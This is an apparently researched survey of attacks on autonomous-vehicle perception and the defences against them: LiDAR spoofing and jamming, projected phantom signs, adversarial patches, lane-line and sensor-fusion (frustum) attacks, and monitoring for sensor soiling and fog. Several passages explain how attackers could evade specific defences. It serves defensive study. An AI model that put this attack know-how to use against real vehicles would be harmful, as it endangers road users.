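A car's record of its own movement can also reveal false returns. Many vehicles estimate their position by lining up successive LiDAR scans with each other or with a map, which is called simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). False points can make the scans line up wrongly, so the car appears to have moved when it hasn't. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that works even in city streets and indoor spaces, where the many walls and corners often made earlier versions fail.

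ISD-SLAM, a defence developed by Nagata and colleagues, compares the LiDAR's position estimate with one from dead reckoning, which adds up the movements that the vehicle's inertial sensors measure. A laser can't directly change those measurements. Nagata and colleagues report that this comparison detects spoofing accurately and reduces the position error that spoofing causes.

However, inertial errors grow over time. If a sensor misreads acceleration by a constant b, the position error after t seconds is ½·b·t². With b = 0.01 metres per second squared, that is 0.5 metres after 10 seconds and 18 metres after a minute. Dead reckoning therefore exposes sudden jumps better than slow drift, and a car can't rely on it alone for long.

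### Real objects that hide a car

An attacker can also hide a car from the detector without a laser, by putting a specially shaped object on its roof or positioning ordinary objects around it. The extra points come from real echoes, so random timing and fingerprints don't help. The objects also cast real shadows and may have been there for as long as the car has been in view, so checks for missing shadows or sudden appearances may not help either.

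*An Online Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, SenSys 2024) proposes removing the extra points before the detector receives the data. (This is a different team from Zhang, Luo and colleagues.) The method first extracts a suspicious cluster of points in front of the vehicle, then searches it for points that come from the attacker's objects and deletes them. Even 100 points can form about 10³⁰ subsets, too many to try, so the method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error where to search.

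The method doesn't require advance knowledge of the number, shape or location of the attacker's objects. That is an advantage over adversarial training, which requires examples of the attack. According to Zhang and colleagues, adversarial training has also done little to reduce attack success rates in earlier studies. They also mention a smoothing filter designed for one particular attack, but it makes the detector less precise on ordinary objects and doesn't work when the attacker uses common items such as cardboard.

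Another earlier approach searched the point cloud for shadows not cast by any detected object. This can reveal a hidden car, but it took 36.5 seconds per scene on average. A vehicle at 50 km/h would cover about 500 metres in that time. The approach also couldn't distinguish a hidden car from a hidden bicycle.

Zhang and colleagues report a high detection rate in simulations and on a real LiDAR test system. They assume the attacker knows everything about the detector, but they consider only attacks that hide a vehicle ahead. An attacker who also knew about the defence might try to keep the extra points out of the suspicious cluster, or arrange them so that the search deletes points from the real car instead. Like image purifiers, a removal method also needs testing on ordinary traffic to measure how often it deletes part of a harmless object.

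### Recovering a jammed scene

Software can often detect jamming because the affected points form a random pattern that rarely occurs otherwise. Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks*, cite a detection method that succeeds at least 90% of the time at cruising speed. Recovering the missing objects is much harder because the point cloud no longer contains them.

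For each direction, the LiDAR records how much light arrives at each moment. During jamming, this full waveform is

A(t) = L(t) + F(t) + N(t),

where L is the light from real objects, F is the attacker's light and N is noise. The sensor finds the highest peak in A, converts its time into a distance and discards the rest of the waveform to save data and time. If the highest peak belongs to the attacker, the reported distance depends on when the attacker's pulse arrived and says nothing about the real object. Yoshida and colleagues tried two standard filters that delete isolated points. The filters removed some of the noise but restored no objects.

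The real echo is often still present in the waveform as a lower peak. Many modern LiDARs make it possible to identify this peak because they measure several directions at once with separate receivers. An attacker's beam is wider than the sensor by the time it arrives, so all the receivers record the same false pulses at the same times. The real echoes differ between receivers because each comes from a different part of the scene.

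The simplest way to use this is to average the waveforms and subtract the average from each one. In simulated jamming of recorded drives, this method placed at most 45% of the points within half a metre of their true positions. Some false pulses remained, and the subtraction also weakened the real echoes.

Yoshida and colleagues trained a neural network, PULSAR-Net, to label each moment of the waveform as background, a real echo or an attack pulse. The system deletes the attack pulses and calculates the distance from the highest remaining peak. With at least four receivers measuring together, it recovered 83 to 90% of the points, compared with about 3% without a defence. Simulated jamming of nuScenes data reduced the mAP of the PointPillars detector from 69.9 to 0, and reconstruction brought it back to about 64. The mAP of another detector, CenterPoint, recovered to about 59, compared with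 72.7 without jamming.

Measuring several directions at once was essential. With one receiver at a time, the network recovered 68% of the points on nuScenes, but PointPillars' mAP stayed below 1. The share of recovered points can therefore make a reconstruction look much more useful for object detection than it is.

The researchers then worked with a major supplier to build a LiDAR that could output the full waveform, and jammed it with a known attack. They had trained the network only on simulated data. In stationary scenes, one detector found 92% of the vehicles that jamming had erased. All three detectors scored at least as well on the reconstructed data as on data without jamming. Yoshida and colleagues think the waveform provided extra information, but the comparison included only four stationary scenes, so chance could also partly explain the result.

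In driving scenes at up to 30.5 km/h, the detector found 73% of the erased vehicles. The researchers couldn't repeat the drives without jamming, so it isn't clear how many of the remaining 27% the detector would have missed anyway. They also didn't count the false objects that reconstruction may have created during the drives. The mAP scores reflect such errors but don't show whether a false object would have appeared in the car's path.

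PULSAR-Net processes about 32 scans a second on a powerful desktop graphics card, which is fast enough for perception software that runs at 10 to 20 scans a second. Yoshida and colleagues suggest switching it on only when a separate detector detects jamming. This would save computation and keep the network from altering ordinary scans, but the car would lose this protection whenever that detector missed an attack.

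The method assumes that an attacker can't send different pulses to different receivers. That would require aiming several very thin beams at a moving sensor, which Yoshida and colleagues consider impractical at long range. They randomly varied the timing and strength of the simulated training attacks to make them less regular than known jamming, but they don't describe any attack optimised against the network itself.

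Most existing LiDARs don't output the waveform, so a carmaker can't add this defence through a software update to the car. Yoshida and colleagues therefore call on LiDAR manufacturers to make the waveform available.

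## Can the car check that what it sees is plausible?

Plausibility checks test whether a reported object could be real, for example whether a sign would hang in that spot or whether a pedestrian could keep pace with the traffic. They don't need any trace of tampering in the data, so they can catch a stop sign projected onto a wall, which keyed codes can't. But they also accept every deception that looks believable, such as a stolen stop sign on a genuine pole.

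*AD²* (2026) describes a classifier that runs on the images alone, before the car accepts any result from its driving model. It compares images from cameras with overlapping views, and successive frames from each camera. A sticker on one lens should make that camera's view disagree with an overlapping one, but a sticker on a road sign appears in both.

GhostBusters, which checks for projected objects, and a module that checks lane lines both run after a network has proposed an object or a line. They check the pixels again before the car accepts the proposal. PercepGuard, which checks movement, runs later still and doesn't use the pixels. Like the comparison of two networks by Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, it looks for a contradiction in the finished results.

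### Is it a solid object or a picture of one?

*Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GhostBusters, showed that two commercial advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS) treated flat images as real objects. A Tesla Model X stopped in the middle of a road because a stop sign appeared for 125 milliseconds in a digital billboard advertisement. In another test, an image of a pedestrian projected onto the road made a Tesla brake from 29 to 23 km/h, although the car also had radar and ultrasonic sensors. These cars had hardware from 2020 or earlier, so the results may not apply to current models.

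The researchers compared hundreds of such phantoms with real objects and found seven differences that a camera can pick up. GhostBusters uses four of them, with a small network for each. One network assesses the light, since a projection adds its own light to whatever the wall reflects. Another assesses the context, such as whether the sign hangs in mid-air or in the corner of an advertisement. A third assesses the surface, since a sign projected onto a hedge has leaves showing through it. The fourth assesses depth, since a projected sign lies flat on its background instead of standing clear of it as a real one does. GhostBusters then combines the four results. A single network might have learned to rely on one cue and failed whenever that cue was missing.

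In tests, GhostBusters detected 99.4% of phantoms with no false alarms. If n real objects cause no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n, or 0.3% for 1,000 objects. The researchers also report that phantoms fooled seven sign detectors between 81.2% and 99.7% of the time without GhostBusters, and 0.01% of the time with it. Missing 0.6% of phantoms should leave a success rate of roughly 0.5%, so the two results probably come from different thresholds or test images.

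Nassi and colleagues also tested GhostBusters against adversarial machine-learning attacks. An informed attacker has to mislead the combined result of four networks that use different evidence, which should be harder than misleading one. But all four rely on the same camera, so a white-box attacker can include them all in a single optimisation. An attacker can avoid the check more simply by using a printed sign instead of a projected one. A printed sign on a board has its own surface, reflects daylight and stands clear of the hedge behind it, so only its position might look wrong.

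### Does it move like its label?

An attacker could mount a screen on the back of a car and display a pattern that makes the detector in the car behind label it as a person. The car behind might then brake hard on a motorway. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) presents PercepGuard, which checks whether an object's label matches its movement. A pedestrian's bounding box is usually tall and narrow and drifts towards the edge of the picture as the car passes, while the box around a car ahead is wider and tends to stay in the middle.

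For each tracked object, PercepGuard receives one box per frame, b_i = (x, y, h, w), which gives the position of the box's centre, its height and its width. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one frame to the next, updates that memory and names the class that best fits the movement so far:

g_i = R(b_i, g_{i−1}) and c′ = the most probable class given g_i.

Here g_i is the memory after frame i and R is the learned update. PercepGuard raises an alarm if c′ differs from the detector's label c once enough frames have arrived. A wrong label would be hard to detect from a single frame, because a pedestrian crossing in front of a waiting car and a mislabelled car ahead can both appear as a "person" in the middle of the picture.

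Five frames were enough for the check in the tests. Man and colleagues convert this to 0.17 seconds for a camera at 30 frames a second. But their recordings had only five frames a second, so the five frames covered nearly a second of movement. At 30 frames a second, five frames contain much less movement, and the check may need more of them. The 125-millisecond billboard sign would have appeared in about four frames at that rate.

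On real driving recordings with five classes of road user, PercepGuard raised false alarms for 5% of objects. If errors on different objects are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a street with 20 objects is 64%. Man and colleagues therefore recommend that PercepGuard report an anomaly to the planner rather than make the planner ignore the object. A version trained only on simulated traffic raised false alarms for 17% of real objects.

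PercepGuard detected at least 99.6% of attacks that didn't take it into account. The adaptive attacker, who knew the detector and PercepGuard completely, searched for changes Δ to the video that minimise

‖Δ‖ + μ₁·L_label + μ₂·L_motion,

where L_label is low when the detector reports "person", L_motion is low when PercepGuard agrees, and μ₁ and μ₂ set the balance. Detection fell to 98.7% for the smallest patches and 85.7% for the largest, which could cover the whole back of most cars in the recordings.

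The camera measures only relative movement, which an attacker can exploit. When two cars travel at the same speed, the one ahead barely moves in the picture. The attacker then only has to make its box tall and narrow for it to look like a person standing in front of a stationary car. Man and colleagues therefore added the car's own speed and its speed relative to the object to PercepGuard's inputs. A reading of 50 km/h, for example, shows that the car isn't stationary. They tested this version in a driving simulator against adaptive attackers who controlled different sensors.

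| Sensors under the attacker's control | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Camera | 99.4% |
| Camera and LiDAR | 97.9% |
| Camera and speed sensor | 85.3% |
| Camera, LiDAR and speed sensor | 72.7% |

The speed sensor matters more than the LiDAR because the growth or shrinkage of a box already gives a rough idea of relative speed. An attacker would have to get within a few centimetres of the car to tamper with the speed sensor, so the attacks in the last two rows would be hard to carry out.

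The paper's abstract reports a 5% false-alarm rate and a 99% detection rate under adaptive attack, but the two come from different data. PercepGuard achieved the 99% in the simulator, where its false-alarm rate was 8%. The improvement from 85.7% to 99.4% is also between real recordings and simulated ones, so the speed data may not explain all of it. The same problem affects a test with a much stronger attacker, who could alter everything in the picture except the sky. PercepGuard detected 42.4% of these attacks on real recordings without speed data, and 96.9% in the simulator with it.

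Man and colleagues also drove behind a vehicle with a screen on its back, and used a projector in some runs. PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks. Both misses occurred at about 3 km/h, a believable speed for a pedestrian. It detected every adaptive attack, but these used the smallest patch size, which had rarely evaded PercepGuard in the digital tests either.

PercepGuard did less well in tests by other researchers. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) ran it on 147 attacked sequences in which cars were misclassified as pedestrians. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.781, so at least one of the two was about 78% or lower. The paper proposes a rival defence, which scored 0.812 to 0.834. The researchers acknowledge that suitable sequences were hard to construct.

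*A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that shifts bounding boxes slightly so that the car predicts the wrong path for another vehicle. PercepGuard raised an alarm in only 4 of 400 attacked scenes. The label stays correct and the movement still fits it, so there is no contradiction for PercepGuard to detect. Man and colleagues designed PercepGuard to catch false labels, and they acknowledge that it can't help with hidden objects.

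Some of the same researchers later developed a check based on an object's component parts. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) reports that adaptive attackers needed changes 30 times stronger than those in earlier attacks on object trackers.

Stop signs and speed limit signs both stay still, so movement does little to distinguish them, although PercepGuard did flag stop signs displayed on a moving vehicle. Man and colleagues describe earlier work by Gürel and colleagues that checks a sign's colour, text and shape against each other. A speed limit label on an octagon would fail this check, unless the sticker also makes the system misread the shape.

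### Is there a line under the lane line?

Lane detectors can report a line where the road has none, and the car may then steer along it. Xu, Ju and Wagner, in *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack* (2021), add a small network that compares each proposed line with the image. (They are a different team from Xu, Evans and Qi, who proposed feature squeezing.)

A lane line can curve either way and narrows with distance, so the module straightens it first to make it easier for a small network to assess. It fits a smooth curve through the points from the lane detector, takes a short row of pixels across the curve at each point, and stacks the rows into an upright strip. A real line appears as a stripe of paint down the strip, while a false one may show only bare asphalt. A three-layer network then labels the strip real or fake. For training, the researchers made false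 lines that start on a real one and drift away from it farther down the road.

They tested attacks that made faint changes to every pixel and attacks that placed a bold patch in the scene, equivalent to about 90 centimetres square on the road just in front of the car. In the adaptive attacks, the attacker first made the lane detector report a false line, then altered the pixels along that line until the checker accepted it. The table shows how many false lines the module missed at different settings.

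| Real lines rejected | Faint changes, checker unknown to attacker | Faint changes, adaptive | Road patch, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.0% | 49.6% | 9.9% |
| 2% | 7.5% | 21.0% | 5.6% |
| 5% | 3.6% | 8.2% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.6% | 4.8% | 1.0% |

The paper's main results use a setting close to the 5% row, where the module detects about 90% of adaptive attacks with faint changes. But if the camera sees four lines at 30 frames a second, rejecting 5% of real lines causes six false alarms a second. Rejecting 1% still causes more than one a second, and at that setting the module misses half of these attacks. Patches are a more realistic threat on a road, and the module detects them much better.

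The two-stage attack is probably not the strongest possible. The researchers separated the stages because they couldn't calculate a gradient through the straightening step. An attacker could use a smooth substitute for that step, as others have done for image filters, and pursue both goals at once.

The module adds only about 10% to the lane detector's running time and works without retraining it. But the module doesn't recover the real line, so a car that rejects a false one may have no lane to follow. White tape stuck on the road could also pass the check, because the strip being checked would contain a convincing stripe.

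### When only one sensor sees the pedestrian

All these checks depend mainly on the camera. A second type of sensor provides evidence that a sticker or a projector can't easily change. But if the camera shows a pedestrian 20 metres ahead and the LiDAR detects nothing there, the car can't tell from this disagreement alone whether someone has projected the pedestrian onto the road or the pedestrian is real and someone is jamming the LiDAR.

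The probabilities show why the disagreement can't settle the question. Given these two reports, the odds that the pedestrian is real are

[π / (1 − π)] · [d_C · m_L] / [f_C · (1 − f_L)],

where π is the chance, before either report, that a pedestrian is in that spot. The camera detects a real pedestrian with probability d_C and reports a non-existent one with probability f_C. The LiDAR misses a real pedestrian with probability m_L and invents one with probability f_L.

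With prior odds of 1 to 100, d_C = 0.95, m_L = 0.05, f_C = 0.001 and a negligible f_L, the odds that the pedestrian is real are about 0.48, or a 32% chance. These are ordinary error rates, which an attacker changes. A good projection raises f_C to nearly 1, reducing the chance to about 0.05%. Successful jamming raises m_L to nearly 1, increasing the chance to about 90%. The car receives the same two reports in every case and can't determine from them which error rates apply.

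The car still has to act when its camera and LiDAR disagree. It could brake if either sensor reports a pedestrian, or only if both do. Suppose an attacker can fool the camera with probability 0.3 and the LiDAR with probability 0.1, independently of each other. Under the first rule, faking a pedestrian works 37% of the time because it requires fooling only one sensor, while hiding a pedestrian works 3% of the time because it requires fooling both. Under the second rule, faking a pedestrian works 3% of the time and hiding one works 37% of the time.

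Hitting a pedestrian is usually far worse than braking for nothing, which favours the first rule. Nassi and colleagues suspect that such a "better safe than sorry" policy made the Tesla brake for a projection that its other sensors hadn't detected. But a needless hard stop on a motorway can cause a rear-end collision, so an attacker can exploit this caution too.

Radar could help settle disagreements between the other sensors, but its readings should not carry equal weight. It works in fog and rain, but its angular resolution is poor and pedestrians return only a weak echo, so a missing radar detection is weaker evidence against a pedestrian than against a lorry. Cameras work less well in the dark. The sensors will therefore sometimes disagree without an attacker, and an alarm that ignores these differences would often go off falsely.

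### One deception for two sensors

Combining sensors makes many attacks harder. As the *SoK* by Zhang, Luo and colleagues points out, a false reading affects later modules only if it dominates the combined result. An attacker can achieve this by making several sensors wrong in the same way, so that their readings don't conflict.

Man and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to attack several sensors at once, because the attacker must understand each system and synchronise the attacks precisely. This argument is good when the attacker uses a laser on the LiDAR and a projector on the camera. It is weaker for Cao and colleagues' attack in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), which used one physical object to mislead both sensors. An object's shape determines both how it looks to the camera and where laser pulses bounce off it, so a single shape can affect both sensors' networks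 without synchronisation.

Such an object is still solid, however, so the LiDAR measures points on its surface even if the network doesn't put a box around them. A car could be programmed not to drive into any sizeable group of points above the road, however its networks classify it. It would then need a way to avoid stopping for steam, spray and plastic bags.

Hallyburton and colleagues (2022) instead manipulated the LiDAR data so that it still agreed with the camera. The *SoK* by Khan and colleagues calls these frustum attacks and describes them as harder to detect because the two sensors remain consistent. A frustum is the widening block of space behind one box in the camera image. Under late fusion, the car typically projects the LiDAR's 3D box into the image and accepts the pair if the two boxes overlap by more than a threshold.

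The weakness lies in the projection. A point at sideways position X, height Y and distance Z appears in the image at

u = F·X / Z and v = F·Y / Z,

where F is the camera's focal length. If X, Y and Z all double, u and v stay the same. False LiDAR points can therefore move an object along the camera's line of sight without leaving its box.

The false object's size limits how far an attacker can move it. If the false box has the same real dimensions as the true one but is k times as far away, it appears k times narrower and k times shorter. When it lies entirely inside the camera's box, the overlap (the shared area divided by the total area) is 1/k². With a threshold of 0.5, k can be as large as 1.41, so a car 20 metres away could appear to be 28 metres away and still pass the check. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h covers the extra 8 metres in 0.6 seconds. An attacker who also enlarges the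 false object could move it farther. A stricter threshold would limit how far attackers could move the object but would reject more real pairs, since ordinary boxes never match perfectly.

Khan and colleagues also simulated an attack that combines an infrared laser with LiDAR spoofing. They report that the fused system accepted false objects with high confidence and that single-sensor defences couldn't detect them. The simulation supports their point about the fusion logic, but it doesn't show whether anyone could coordinate the two signals against a moving car.

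### Using the rest of the scene

One reply is to compare the car's conclusions with parts of the scene that the attacker hasn't touched. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *PhyScout*, do this with keypoints, which are small, distinctive details such as the corner of a window. PhyScout follows these points over several frames and calculates their positions in three dimensions. From the car's estimated movement, it then predicts where each one should appear next. The average error over N matched points can be written as

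e = (1/N) · Σ ‖z_i − P(T, p_i)‖,

where z_i is the place where the camera finds point i, p_i is its calculated position in space, T is the car's estimated movement, and P projects the point into the new image. If someone feeds the car a false GPS position, the buildings won't shift as predicted and e grows.

PhyScout uses separate rules for different contradictions: a sudden jump in the car's position, a gradual drift, an object that appears or vanishes, a label that doesn't fit the object's appearance, and a result that flickers from frame to frame. If an attack makes the detector miss a parked lorry, the lorry's keypoints are still in the picture, which contradicts the detector's result. Flickering is a useful sign because many attacks work only from certain distances and angles, though attackers have good reason to make theirs steadier.

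Xu, Deng and colleagues tested PhyScout in a simulator, on recorded data and on a real vehicle. They report that it detected every spoofing attack they tried, each within 100 milliseconds, using an ordinary processor instead of a graphics card. That speed is a clear advantage over many defences based on large neural networks. The perfect detection rate may not hold against an attacker who plans around the keypoints.

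Keypoints could in principle expose a false LiDAR distance, but geometry makes this hard straight ahead. When the car drives forward by b metres, a stationary point that was u pixels from the centre of the image moves outwards by

u·b / (Z − b)

pixels. For a point 25 pixels from the centre and 40 metres away, one metre of driving produces a shift of 0.64 pixels. At a false distance of 50 metres, the expected shift would be 0.51. The difference of about an eighth of a pixel is easily lost in noise. After 10 metres of driving it grows to about 2 pixels, which the software might detect. If the object is another car travelling at the same speed, its points don't shift at all, and this calculation can't recover its distance.

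Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PhySense*, consider objects together instead of one at a time. They represent the scene as a graph that links objects to each other and to their own past, then use a conditional random field to find the most plausible overall interpretation. In general form, this method chooses the labels y₁, y₂ and so on that maximise

Σ A(y_i) + Σ B(y_i, y_j),

where A measures how well a label fits its own object and B how well the labels of two linked objects fit together. The label "speed limit" might score well for a stickered sign by itself, but a stop line beneath the sign and cars halting beside it would favour "stop". Yu and colleagues validated the system on datasets and in real driving tests, and report that it withstood adaptive attacks. A deserted road gives such a method fewer relationships to use.

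Language models can apply similar reasoning without an engineer writing down each relationship. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024) presents HUDSON, a driving agent based on a large language model that checks perception results across several frames. In one case study, the car identifies a stop sign for three frames, then an attacker changes the label to a speed limit. HUDSON detects the change and slows down for a possible stop sign. In another, the attacker relabels the vehicle ahead as a stop sign, but HUDSON identifies the label as implausible in context and maintains its speed.

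These examples show the kind of contradiction a language model can find, but not how often it would find one. The first example also depends on three earlier frames in which the classifier labeled the sign correctly. If a sticker fooled the classifier from the moment the sign came into view, there would be no correct label to contradict the wrong one, and the model would have to rely on context, such as a map or a stop line.

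A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, could check the sign itself. MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) used such models in training their sign classifiers, not to check results on the road. A vision-language checker would receive the same manipulated image as the detector, so its agreement would be independent evidence only if the manipulation didn't mislead both.

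## How does a car notice a degraded sensor, and what does it do then?

If mud covers a camera's lens, the detector may miss a pedestrian and give the same output as it would for an empty road. A car therefore needs a separate estimate of how well each sensor is working. Most degradation isn't caused by an attacker, but the monitors that make this estimate may also detect deliberate dazzling.

### Where the trouble starts

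*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) classifies faults in the sensors that observe a car's surroundings. Dust or smoke in the air lowers the contrast of camera images and adds false points to LiDAR scans. Mud or insects on a protective window create blind spots or weaken the signal. Strong sunlight saturates a sensor and makes it miss objects. Dust on the image sensor leaves dark spots that never move. Water inside the housing can cause a short circuit and total failure.

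The fault's location affects what the car can do about it. A washer can remove mud from a lens but can't reach dust on the chip behind it. The two also look different, because mud on the lens is too close to be in focus and appears as a soft-edged smear, while dust on the chip casts a sharper shadow.

### Finding dirt on a lens

The front camera usually sits behind the windscreen, where the wipers can keep its view clear. The surround-view cameras, which cover the area close to the car, are mounted outside and catch the mud and water that the tyres throw up. *SoilingNet* (2019) gave the first formal definition of soiling detection for these cameras. Developers usually train a network on images from dirty lenses, labelled to show where the dirt is.

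*WoodScape* (2019), a collection of driving images from surround-view cameras, distinguishes opaque soiling, typically mud or dust, from transparent soiling, typically water or ice, although water often produces opaque regions too. Annotators outlined the soiled regions in 5,000 images, and a small network trained to classify the soiling reached a precision of 84.5%, which means that roughly one in six of its reports was wrong. Precision doesn't count the dirt that the network missed, which is the more dangerous error here.

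A car also needs to know how much of its view it has lost, and where. *TiledSoilingNet* (2020) divides the image into tiles and estimates the soiled share of each one:

c_k = soiled pixels in tile k / all pixels in tile k.

If mud covers 1,024 of the 4,096 pixels in a tile, the covered fraction c_k is 0.25. The car could ignore that much mud in a tile that shows only sky, but start the washer if the tile shows the next lane. Estimating one number per tile is faster than labelling every pixel, which matters on a car's small processor.

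Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025), in *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, found that networks that label each pixel performed better than the faster tile-level classification. They also found that some annotations in the WoodScape data were imprecise and that there was leakage between the training and test images. Leakage can occur, for example, when nearly identical frames from one drive end up in both sets, so a network can score well by memorizing a particular splash of mud. Earlier scores on this dataset may therefore be too high. A much smaller, cleaned-up selection of images gave comparable results after far less training.

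Images taken through a dirty lens are slow to collect. Some researchers dripped water on one lens and kept a second lens beside it clean, which gave them matching pairs of pictures. The SoilingNet team found that real raindrops hit the lens much harder than dripped water does. *Let's Get Dirty* (2019) uses a generative network to add artificial dirt to clean images, which produces more training examples but can leave out kinds of dirt that nobody thought to imitate.

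### Fog, glare and failed pixels

Fog has no edges to outline, but it reduces contrast in a predictable way. An object with contrast C₀ at close range has, at distance d, the contrast

C(d) = C₀ · e^(−βd),

where β describes how dense the fog is. By convention, visibility ends where 5% of the contrast remains, at a distance of about 3/β. Suppose that a lane marking 40 metres ahead shows half the contrast of an identical one 20 metres ahead. Then e^(−20β) = 0.5, so β is about 0.035 per metre and visibility is about 86 metres. The estimate fails if the farther marking is simply more worn, so a real system would average over many markings and frames.

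Glare is easier to measure, because software can count the pixels at their maximum value. While the car moves, the brightness of a working pixel keeps changing, so a pixel whose value hardly varies over several seconds is probably stuck or covered. Sensor chips already correct isolated defects, usually by filling the gap from neighbouring pixels. A large failed region has no working pixels nearby to copy from, and a smooth repair would hide the fault from the detector, so the chip needs to report how much it has corrected. A camera can also test itself by sending a known pattern instead of a picture. If the pattern arrives intact, the electronics and the cable are working, but the test can't detect mud on the lens.

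A simple monitor can be reliable within narrow limits. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (Ma, Yan and Wu, 2026; a different team from those behind DiffSign and DisPatch) describes a monitor for surveillance cameras that checks for only two signs of trouble: a loss of texture, as when something covers the lens, and an abrupt change in brightness. On one public collection of tampering footage, it found 66.7% of the covered-lens cases within its declared scope and 1.6% of those outside it. It raised no false alarms in about nine hours of normal footage, but that is too little footage to rule out a rate of one every three hours.

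Ma and colleagues also found that one such rule can disable another. A monitor may ignore rapid changes in brightness to avoid false alarms, but with the wrong settings, that rule stops the abrupt-change alarm from ever going off. A car faces the same problem whenever it drives into a tunnel.

*Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026) covers far more conditions. Driving datasets rarely record the severity of fog or blur in each image, so the researchers applied twelve artificial degradations of known severity to images based on KITTI, a German driving dataset. They trained a network to estimate the type, severity and location of the degradation in an image, along with an overall health score for the camera. They then tested it on photographs of real fog, rain and snow without further training. It did better than general-purpose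 monitors that score image quality and ones that detect unfamiliar inputs.

The comparison with unfamiliar-input detectors is the interesting one, because such detectors seem to need no list of faults. One common design converts each image into a list of features z and measures how far they lie from those of the training images:

s(x) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

where μ is the average of the training features and Σ describes how they normally vary. A large score means that the image is unusual, which isn't the same as unreadable. A carnival parade in bright sun could score high although the camera is working perfectly. A wet night could score low, because the training set contained many wet nights, even if the detector misses half the pedestrians. A monitor trained on degradation avoids some of these errors, but it may fail on a fault that isn't on its list. A car could reasonably run both.

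### Does restoring the picture help the detector?

Software could also try to remove the fog or rain from the image before the detector sees it. For fog, the standard model of a pixel is

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = e^(−βd),

where J is the clear-weather value, A is the brightness of the fog and t is the share of light that gets through. Solving for J gives

J = (I − A)/t + A.

Suppose that a pedestrian differs from the background by 60 brightness steps on a clear day and that t is 0.1. In the fog, the difference shrinks to 6 steps. If the camera's noise is typically 2 steps, the difference is three times the noise. Dividing by t restores the 60 steps but also raises the noise to 20, so the ratio is still three. The restored picture looks much clearer to a person but contains no new information about the pedestrian. If t falls to 0.02, the difference is only 1.2 steps, and the pedestrian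 mostly disappears in the noise. A trained restoration network might still draw a convincing empty road there, and it has the same risk of erasing or inventing objects as a diffusion purifier.

Restoration can nevertheless help a detector trained only on clear images, because a difference of 60 steps is closer to its training data. Training the detector on foggy images could have the same effect without a separate restoration step. Restoration can recover more in rain, because a falling drop hides a given pixel for only a frame or so, and neighbouring frames may show what was behind it. A drop on the lens, however, keeps covering the same pixels from frame to frame.

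The measurements described earlier are mixed. The filters that Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested gave no reliable gain on average, but those were off-the-shelf filters feeding a path planner, so the result doesn't show how well a detector would work on images cleaned by a network trained to remove rain. HDR did help the detector in the laser test in *SoK*, but its extra exposures record light that the ordinary image had lost, which dehazing can't do.

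This difference helps in judging product claims. In April 2025, Tesla announced "direct photon counting", which it said eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. Better use of the raw sensor readings could well recover detail that ordinary image processing discards, but it can't recover anything from a pixel that was already saturated.

### What to do about an alarm

Soiling detectors exist largely to trigger lens cleaning. *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022) separates static soiling, such as dried mud, from dynamic soiling, such as water and foam, which moves across the picture. Some of the foam comes from the washer's own detergent, so cleaning can briefly make the view worse, and the monitor has to wait before deciding whether the cleaning has worked. It would be sensible not to wash every camera at once.

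If cleaning fails or doesn't apply, the car can rely less on the affected sensor. A common way to combine a camera's distance estimate z_C with a LiDAR's estimate z_L is

z = (z_C/σ_C² + z_L/σ_L²) / (1/σ_C² + 1/σ_L²),

where σ_C and σ_L are the typical errors. If the camera estimates 50 metres, the LiDAR estimates 40 and both have a typical error of 2 metres, the result is 45. If the monitor raises the camera's error to 6 metres because of dirt, the result becomes 41. This works only when another sensor measures the same thing. LiDAR can't read a speed limit, and a car with cameras alone has no other type of sensor to turn to. An attacker could also dazzle the camera so that the car gives more weight to a LiDAR already under attack.

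Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026), in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, propose replacing a whole module with a verified backup when the vehicle behaves abnormally. A detector compares the vehicle's behaviour with a model of normal operation and triggers the switch if the difference exceeds a threshold. They tested their detection methods on a small laboratory vehicle by blinding its depth camera and by tampering with its perception software. A backup copy of the software solves the tampering problem but doesn't help with a blinded camera if it reads the same camera, so their design also calls for different types of sensor. The laboratory tests can't show how safe the switch would be at motorway speed.

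Slowing down helps in nearly every case, because the car then needs to see less far ahead. To stop before a stationary obstacle that comes into view at distance D, the car's speed v must satisfy

v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ D,

where t is the time before braking begins and a is the deceleration. With a = 5 metres per second squared, the highest safe speeds are:

| Distance at which the obstacle becomes visible | Braking begins after 1 second | Braking begins after 5 seconds |
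|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 42 km/h | 16 km/h |
| 50 m | 64 km/h | 31 km/h |
| 100 m | 97 km/h | 55 km/h |
| 200 m | 144 km/h | 94 km/h |

An automated system that is still working might need one second to react, while a driver who has to look up, understand the warning and find the brake might need five. In thick fog, a car that plans to rely on its driver would therefore have to travel at no more than about half the speed of one that brakes by itself. But a car doing 31 km/h on a motorway is a hazard to the lorry behind it, so the best speed also depends on the traffic.

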